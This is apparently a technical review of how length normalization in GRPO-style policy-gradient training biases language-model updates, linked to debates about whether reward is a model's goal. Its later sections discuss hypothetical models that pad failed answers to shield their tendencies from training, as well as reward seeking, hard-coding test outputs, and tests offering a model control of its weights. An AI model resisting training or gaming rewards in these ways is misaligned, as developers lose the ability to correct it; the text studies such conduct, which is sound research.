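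This also applies to the web agent. With a success rate of 35%, if every success took 5.1 steps and every failure 12.5, dividing by steps would give the true gradient times 0.155, and dividing by the constant 10 would give the true gradient times 0.1. For a single task with plain advantages, the two updates would point in the same direction, so the 2.4-fold gap that Bai and colleagues emphasize can't by itself explain the extra steps. Variation in length among failures could explain them, since some web trajectories end early with a wrong answer and others run to the step limit.

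The variation also has to be large. With the probabilities in the example, the update lowers the success rate only if the long success takes more than about 32.7 times as many steps as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 sets of probabilities for the same three outcomes. The update direction lowered the success rate for none of them at a ratio of 10, for 25 of them at a ratio of 25, and for 156 at a ratio of 100. These counts don't measure how often the problem occurs in real training, but they suggest that it would be rare for web agents with a limit of 30 steps. Lengths in tokens can vary more, since a model may use 60 tokens on one attempt at a problem and 6,000 on another.

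#### A different measure of distance

Whether the example does harm also depends on how the program measures the size of a change to the policy. An ordinary gradient treats equal changes in logits as equally large, while the natural gradient measures how much the probabilities change relative to their current values.

With the natural gradient, the numbers −0.00189, +0.00901 and −0.00712 become the changes in the three-outcome policy's probabilities instead of its logits. The long success still loses probability, but so does the failure, and the success rate rises. Schwab proves that the natural gradient always raises the success rate for rewards of 0 and 1 if the policy can adjust the probability of every outcome freely and each outcome always gets the same reward.

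A neural network can't do that, because changing one parameter affects many responses. Schwab restricts the three-outcome policy to a single parameter, and increasing it raises the success rate. The divided update lowers this parameter, even with the natural gradient. Language-model developers also don't normally train with the natural gradient. FlashREINFORCE, for example, uses AdamW, which follows neither direction exactly.

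#### One baseline for easy and hard requests

Another of Schwab's examples is closer to the way FlashREINFORCE computes its baseline. Three-quarters of requests are easy and always succeed. On the rest, the agent chooses with equal probability between a 10-step action that succeeds 25% of the time and a 1-step action that succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate over all requests is about 0.84, so the expected effective scores for the hard requests are

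$$\frac{0.25-0.84}{10}\approx-0.06\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5-0.84}{1}\approx-0.34$$

The update favors the 10-step action, although it is slower and less reliable. Even the natural gradient points the wrong way here, because the agent can choose its action but not whether the action succeeds.

The baseline causes this error. If the program instead subtracted 0.375, the success rate on the hard requests alone, the scores would be −0.0125 and +0.125, and the update would favor the better action. GRPO's group average estimates this kind of baseline.

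The examples show only that dividing by length doesn't guarantee improvement, not that FlashREINFORCE makes its agents worse. As Schwab notes, the full method also corrects for outdated policies, discards some trajectories and uses an adaptive optimizer, and its reported results are good.

### Why no single score describes the update

The divided update is not, in general, the gradient of any fixed score, so training as a whole doesn't maximize a length-adjusted reward.

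If an update is the gradient of a fixed score, the gains and losses it assigns cancel along any path that returns to the starting policy. They need not cancel for the divided update, because its baseline $b$ moves with the success rate. The baseline term is $-b$ times the change in average $1/L$, so shortening responses is penalized more when the success rate is high.

In an example with the three outcomes, the success rate starts at 60%, made up of 10% short successes and 50% long ones.

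1. Raise short successes from 10% to 50% at the expense of long ones. The average $1/L$ rises by 0.396, and the baseline term falls by $0.6\times0.396\approx0.238$.
2. Turn failures into long successes until the success rate is 90%. Both take 100 steps, so the baseline term contributes nothing.
3. Cut short successes back to 10% in favor of long ones. The average $1/L$ falls by 0.396, and the baseline term rises by $0.9\times0.396\approx0.356$.
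4. Turn long successes into failures until the success rate is 60% again. The baseline term again contributes nothing.

The policy and the reward term, the average of $R/L$, are now the same as at the start, yet the changes add up to a gain of about 0.119. If the divided update were the gradient of a fixed function of the policy, the changes would add up to zero, so it can't be such a gradient.

The trip is possible because this policy can change its success rate and its average $1/L$ separately. A policy can't do this in the exception Schwab allows, where the two gradients are always parallel.

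A different baseline does produce a fixed score. If the program subtracts

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R/L]}{\mathbb{E}[1/L]}$$

instead of the average reward, the expected update always points toward a higher value of this same quantity. It is an average reward in which short trajectories count more. In the three-outcome example, it equals about 0.991 instead of 0.9, and with this baseline the update makes failure less likely. But a policy can raise this weighted average while its ordinary success rate falls, so this baseline doesn't guarantee improvement either. It also differs from a length-weighted baseline like the one in SWE-2, which presumably gives long trajectories more weight.

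### A simulated agent that does worse before it does better

Schwab also ran a small simulation of a whole training run with the divided update. The simulated agent starts each request by choosing among three branches. Completing the task directly takes one step and always earns the full reward of 1. Using a tool takes 50 to 150 steps and earns a moderate to full reward, depending on two further choices. Revising also takes 50 to 150 steps but earns little. At first, the agent uses the tool 80% of the time and each of the other branches 10% of the time, much like the three-outcome policy, and its initial average reward is 0.8548.

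The simulation compares four updates, each with 32 random seeds and 8,192 trajectories. Schwab scaled the step sizes so that all four expected updates were the same size at the start. The table gives the results for batches of 32.

| Update | Change after 512 trajectories | Final average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No division | +0.0213 | 0.9546 |
| Division by the policy's mean length | +0.0212 | 0.9538 |
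| Division by each trajectory's length | −0.0036 | 0.9714 |
| The same, with a separate baseline for each type of request | −0.0035 | 0.9714 |

When the loss was divided by each trajectory's length, the agent initially got slightly worse, as expected from the three-outcome example. It then recovered and finished ahead of the agent trained without the division. Using a separate baseline for each type of request made almost no difference, so GRPO's group average would probably not have prevented the early decline.

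Both the early drop in success rate and the better final result depend on the design of the simulation. The shortest path always earns the full reward, so a preference for short successes eventually leads to the best possible behavior. The same preference could hurt performance if quick answers were less reliable than long ones.

The step size also matters. Dividing by trajectory length makes the updates larger as short trajectories become common, while the undivided update gets no such increase. When Schwab doubled the step size, the undivided update reached 0.9721, slightly better than the divided update at the original step size. The divided update also improved, to 0.9824. It finished ahead at all three step sizes Schwab tried, but it also caused an early drop in performance at each of them.

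The simulation shows that the reversal can persist through hundreds of sampled trajectories. It is a constructed case that does not include a language model, and it provides no evidence of how common the problem is. It comes from a single-author preprint, and Schwab says that generative AI tools helped with the analysis, the experiments and the writing.

Developers could check their own training runs for this problem with a formula from Schwab, which estimates from one trajectory per request whether the expected update would raise or lower the average reward. The trajectories must be independent and come from the current policy. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the three-outcome example, it has the right sign about 75% of the time with 32 trajectories and 95% with 512. A simpler estimate that reuses the same trajectories for every part of the calculation would be misleading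 in small batches, because with fewer than 50 trajectories its average is positive even though the update lowers the success rate.

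## What the cases show about reinforcement and reward

In Schwab's simulation, all agents started with the same policy and reward rule, but whether they improved or declined depended on the update. A control run confirmed that variation in length caused the difference. In that run, every path took 100 steps, so dividing by length only rescaled the update. After Schwab corrected for the scale, the reward curves with and without the division matched to within rounding error.

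Experiments on language models give less clear-cut results. The table shows how response length changed when training stopped dividing the loss by each response's length or number of steps.

| Task | Reward | Change of rule | Length without the division | Was the divisor the only change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Liu and colleagues) | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Response averaging to constant divisor | Wrong answers shorter | No, the standard deviation went too |
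| Mathematics (Nohara and colleagues) | Correctness | Response averaging to token averaging | Wrong answers shorter relative to right ones | Yes, but response averaging was unstable |
| Countdown (Lian) | Correctness | GRPO to DAPO | Longer | No, clipping and the drift penalty differed |
| Mathematics and image questions (Meituan) | Correctness and format, minus a penalty near the token limit | GSPO to GSPO multiplied by length | Longer | Yes |
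| Mathematics with a Python tool (Hu and colleagues) | Correctness | Response averaging to token averaging | Longer by about half | Yes, from one checkpoint |
| Web tasks (Bai and colleagues) | 1 for success, 0 for failure | Division by steps to constant divisor | Fewer steps and shorter responses | Yes, one run per setting |
| Listing objects (*Falcon Perception-HD*) | Minus a penalty for missed and spurious objects | Response averaging to constant divisor | Not reported | Yes |

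Dividing the loss by length has no fixed effect on overall length, even in the comparisons that changed nothing else. But the choice of divisor can change how a model behaves. With the same starting model and the same reward, the two divisors produced web agents that succeeded about equally often but worked differently. Knowing the reward function, the tasks and the starting model would therefore not have been enough to predict how the trained agent would work.

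With one run per setting, some of the difference between the two web agents could be chance. But given the same batch of responses and rewards, two divisors produce different first updates. That difference is not due to chance, and it can be calculated before training starts.

Learning depends on more than the reward. The learning rate also matters, but the divisor is a more interesting case because it favors particular behavior, such as longer failures, among responses with equal reward.

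Length can also affect advantages through the baseline. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes agent training in which the program computes the group's average reward and standard deviation over turns instead of trajectories, so a ten-turn failure counts ten times. If failures have $\Delta$ times as many turns as successes on average, the advantage of each success grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\Delta}$ and that of each failure shrinks by the same factor. With the web agent's initial averages of 12.5 steps for failures and 5.1 for successes, the same rewards would give successes 57% larger advantages and failures 36% smaller ones.

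Conversely, a change in the reward that shouldn't matter can change the update. Suppose a developer uses one baseline for the whole batch and adds 0.4 to the reward of every answer, right or wrong, on half of the prompts. The bonus doesn't change how answers to the same prompt compare, so the true policy gradient stays the same. Schwab shows that the length-divided update does change. The bonus raises the baseline by 0.2, so the effective score of a response of length $L$ rises by $0.2/L$ on the prompts with the bonus and falls by $0.2/L$ on the others. The update now favors shorter responses to the prompts with the bonus and longer responses to the rest. GRPO's group baseline would cancel the bonus.

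### Turner's distinction between reward and goals

These cases fit a view of reward that the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the effect of reward in training is to change the network.

His example is a person who eats pizza with friends and enjoys it. The enjoyment strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about enjoyment only if the person was having them. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting trash in a can may learn to recognize and collect trash without ever wanting someone to press the reward button.

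Turner claims that trained agents will not, by default, value the reward signal above all else. An agent that did would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Turner also claims that reward is an input to a process that reinforces some behavior and weakens other behavior. Unlike a utility function, it does not express how good an outcome is.

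The length experiments are relevant to the claim about what reward is, but they provide almost no evidence about models' goals, because none of them gave a model the choice between getting a reward and completing its task.

The cases also suggest two refinements to Turner's account of reward. First, he describes reward as a reinforcement schedule, but it is only part of the schedule, because under response averaging two wrong answers of different lengths can have the same reward and advantage but get different penalties per token. Second, he writes that reward builds cognition that makes future reward more likely. That is usually true, but in Schwab's three-outcome example the expected update makes failure more likely.

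Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the training environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner makes this argument in reply to a common objection to the claim about goals, which is that training selects for policies that get high reward and so should produce agents that pursue reward. Length bias is a stronger case, because training can favor long failures even though they get no more reward than short ones.

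In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, a family that includes GRPO. He accepts that some other algorithms do find a reward-maximizing policy under suitable conditions. One is value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of how much future reward each situation leads to. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The length experiments can't settle that dispute because they all use policy gradients.

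In December 2025, Turner stood by his main claims but thought training was more likely to produce a model that seeks reward than he had thought in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning could reinforce. He also distinguished seeking reward from what people usually call reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass a test, such as writing the expected outputs into its code. Long failed responses are neither reward seeking nor reward hacking, because they don't earn any reward.

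### Length bias as an estimation error

One reply to Turner's essay agrees that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but points out that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. On this view, length bias is just an error in that search due to a bad estimate of the policy gradient. Shen and colleagues call the length effect a statistical distortion caused by normalization and aggregation choices, not by verifiable rewards themselves. With a constant divisor, training would optimize reward again.

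This is correct for the expected update if the responses are fresh and the program uses plain advantages without clipping. But a training run takes a limited number of noisy steps, and the noise is probably why the average reward fell when Hu and colleagues stopped dividing by length.

Which rule does better can depend on the step size. At half the original step size, Schwab's agents trained with length division earned 0.014 less reward, averaged over the whole run, than those trained without it. They earned 0.002 more at the original step size and 0.007 more at double that size.

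The objection is right about what an unbiased training method optimizes, but correcting the gradient estimate doesn't make reward the trained model's goal. An exact policy gradient makes rewarded responses more likely on the training prompts. A network could come to produce those responses by aiming at correct answers, by aiming at whatever the checker accepts, or by following habits that happened to work. If all three lead to the same responses in training, they get the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine which one the model learns.

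### What the reward does explain

Models became more accurate under most of the divisors, and the reward is the obvious reason. Without it, none of these updates would treat right and wrong answers differently.

The rise in accuracy depends on more than the reward, and the form of the prompt can matter much more than the choice of update. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* tried changing the length divisor, removing the standard deviation, reinforcing only above-average responses, and dividing advantages by the group's mean reward. It concludes that such choices do not matter much over 80 steps at this scale. But GRPO more than doubled the model's accuracy when the prompt contained three worked examples. When the prompt contained only the question, accuracy barely moved, and the two random seeds differed by a factor of seven.

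The reward and the divisor mostly affect different things. A 0/1 reward scores two wrong answers the same, so even a weak bias from the divisor toward the longer one can accumulate. This could explain why the two web agents behaved differently but succeeded equally often.

The separation is incomplete because the reward itself favors length if longer solutions succeed more often. The divisor can also lower the success rate, as in the three-outcome example.

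### Redescribing the update as a surrogate reward

Perhaps a changed update still maximizes a reward, just not the one that the checker gives. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that this is true of many methods. They consider updates of the form

$$\omega_+(\hat p)\,\bar s_+-\omega_-(\hat p)\,\bar s_-$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers in the group, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. The weights $\omega_+$ and $\omega_-$ may depend only on $\hat p$. As the number of responses per prompt grows, the update approaches the gradient of a fixed function $F$ of the success rate $p$, whose slope is

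$$F'(p)=\frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}$$

Thrampoulidis and colleagues call $F$ a surrogate reward. For the ordinary policy gradient, both weights are $p(1-p)$, so the slope is 1 and $F$ is just the success rate. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation changes both weights to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* reaches the same result. Under this surrogate, raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth 2.3 times as much on a question the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The harder question still gets a smaller update overall.

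This description is useful, but the reward function alone still doesn't determine what a model learns. GRPO and Dr. GRPO can use the same checker and have different surrogates, because the surrogate also depends on the update rule.

The policy that maximizes a surrogate can differ from the one that maximizes the checker's reward. Thrampoulidis and colleagues propose adding an entropy term with adjustable strength $\lambda$ to GRPO's surrogate. This term is largest when the model is right half the time. They note that if $\lambda$ is greater than about 1.5, the surrogate is highest at a success rate below 100%. At $\lambda=2$, the formula's maximum is at about 76%, although the checker still gives every right answer a reward of 1.

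#### Why the redescription fails for length division

Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave GRPO's division by length out of their analysis. Their proof relies on the expected gradient of a correct answer pointing in the direction that raises the success rate. Dividing each gradient by the answer's length before averaging adds a push toward short correct answers, so the average may point in a different direction.

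The exception is when all right answers have one length and all wrong answers have one length. As Schwab showed, dividing by length then only multiplies the true gradient by a positive factor. With plain advantages, that factor is the slope of the surrogate. But there is also no incentive to make either kind of answer longer or shorter, because length can't vary within either kind.

Schwab's general criterion shows that this is no coincidence. Consider a policy that can set the probability of every response freely, where some responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Its length-divided update follows a fixed score, and so has a surrogate, exactly when there is no length bias, meaning that all right answers have the same length and all wrong answers have the same length.

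A neural network can't set every probability freely, so a fixed score could exist for some networks, and a policy with a single parameter always has one. But the criterion requires the success rate and the average $1/L$ to move together everywhere, and there is no reason to expect that in a network with billions of parameters. Schwab adds that earlier work had found similar behavior in updates that discount later rewards.

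The effective score still describes each single update, but it changes along with the baseline, so it can't serve as a fixed surrogate.

### Shared openings and the optimizer

In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fontana, Simoni and colleagues express ten methods, including GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, as versions of one formula, then look for effects on training that don't come from the reward.

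If every response in a group begins with the same tokens, the gradient for that opening is the same in each response. The advantages sum to zero, so with equal token weights the opening's contributions to the update cancel. Response averaging instead multiplies the opening's gradient by $\sum_i A_i/L_i$, up to a constant factor. The same sum gave the direction of the length incentive for GSPO. When the right answers are much longer than the wrong ones, the sum is negative, and the update makes the shared opening less likely, even though it preceded both right and wrong answers.

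Fontana and colleagues say short correct answers contribute disproportionately to the gradient for the opening of a response, so the model learns to favor shorter outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also warns that averaging the loss over each response may favor shorter outputs. Shen and colleagues instead emphasize the weaker penalty on long wrong answers.

The push on shared openings is also less systematic than Fontana and colleagues suggest. If the opening has no influence on length or correctness, every opening gets the same average push, and these pushes cancel for the same reason that a constant baseline is harmless. An opening gains or loses probability in the long run only if the responses that follow it have a different average effective score from those that follow other openings.

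Fontana and colleagues show more directly that the size of a reward and the size of an update are separate. They prove that with the AdamW optimizer, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, such as ten, leaves training unchanged, as long as there is no drift penalty and a small constant in AdamW's formula is negligible.

AdamW also keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum. When clipping removes the gradient from the current responses, momentum keeps moving the parameters in the old direction, beyond the limit clipping was supposed to enforce. Part of what a training step reinforces therefore comes from earlier steps.

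### Being shaped by reinforcement and seeking it

A model that pads its wrong answers when the loss is divided by length may appear to be trying to protect itself from the penalty, which would be a different motive from wanting reward.

An agent that wanted only reward would be indifferent to the length of an answer it expected to fail, since the answer scores 0 either way. It would write more only if the extra tokens improved its chances. An agent that wanted to keep its present tendencies would have a reason to pad the answer. For example, under response averaging, the tokens of a 200-token wrong answer with an advantage of −0.5 in a group of four have a total weight of −0.125. If the agent adds 600 tokens of filler and the advantage stays the same, the total is still −0.125, but the original 200 tokens carry only a quarter of it. With a constant divisor, padding would not reduce the weight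 on the original tokens.

A model with no such plan and no information about the loss can develop the same padding, because the update favors long failures over short ones. The table compares what the three kinds of model would do under response averaging.

| Model | Answers likely to be right | Answers likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the current reward | Whatever length is most likely to succeed | No preference about length |
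| Wants to preserve its present tendencies | Shorter, for a stronger boost per token | Longer, for a weaker penalty per token |
| Has neither goal and is shaped by the updates | Tends to become shorter | Tends to become longer |

The last two rows predict the same behavior, so longer failures are not evidence that a model wants to preserve itself. The predictions would differ if the model were wrong about the divisor. A model that pads on purpose acts on what it believes about the loss, so it should stop if it came to believe the divisor was constant. A trained habit depends on the divisor the program used, so it would continue until further training changed it.

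#### Reward-seekers and fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, draws similar distinctions among the motives that training might produce. It uses "fitness-seeker" for a model that pursues reward or something closely connected with having its behavior selected by training. One kind seeks reward in the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another seeks a high return on each individual action, meaning the sum of later rewards, usually with distant ones discounted. A third seeks influence over how the deployed model behaves, even if that means giving up reward.

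Seeking reward and seeking return lead to the same behavior when a single reward comes at the end of an episode, as it usually does for language models. Redwood Research notes that quirks such as clipping can give different actions in an episode conflicting incentives. Dividing the loss by response length is another such quirk, because two failed answers can have the same reward and return while their tokens receive different amounts of reinforcement. An agent that sought reinforcement itself would therefore behave differently from one that sought return.

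An earlier analysis by Redwood Research makes a related distinction between the reward recorded in a log file and the reward that the training program uses. A model that changed only the log would not change how training updates it. When the loss is divided by response length, even the reward used in training does not determine the update by itself.

Redwood Research notes that a return-seeker needn't reason about return before every action, because it could rely on stored conclusions and merely behave as though it wanted return. In familiar situations, such a model would be hard to tell from one with a trained habit. But Redwood does not count fixed patterns such as hard-coding test answers as fitness-seeking, and a habit of writing long failed responses seems closer to those patterns. Redwood also considers return-seeking less plausible when each action is a single token, which is the level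 at which the length divisor sets the strength of reinforcement.

Some reward-seekers might also have a reason to pad. Anders analyzes which kinds of reward-seekers training favors, and distinguishes models that want reward only in the current episode from models that also care about later episodes. A model that cares about later episodes might try to protect its goals from change, and padding could help by weakening the penalty on its present tendencies. Anders considers models that care only about the current episode the most likely outcome and goal-guarding models moderately likely.

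Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" for detecting reward-seekers. The developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated environment, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only current reward should do so, even if it knows that the developers may then not deploy it. But the model may not believe the offer, and training against the test could make it more suspicious.

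An honest test of this kind would not reveal whether a model pads its answers to preserve itself, because a model that wants to keep its present tendencies has no particular reason to maximize its reward and may have good reason to behave well while developers are watching. The length experiments don't answer this question either, because they measured what models wrote and how often they succeeded, not what the models knew about the loss.
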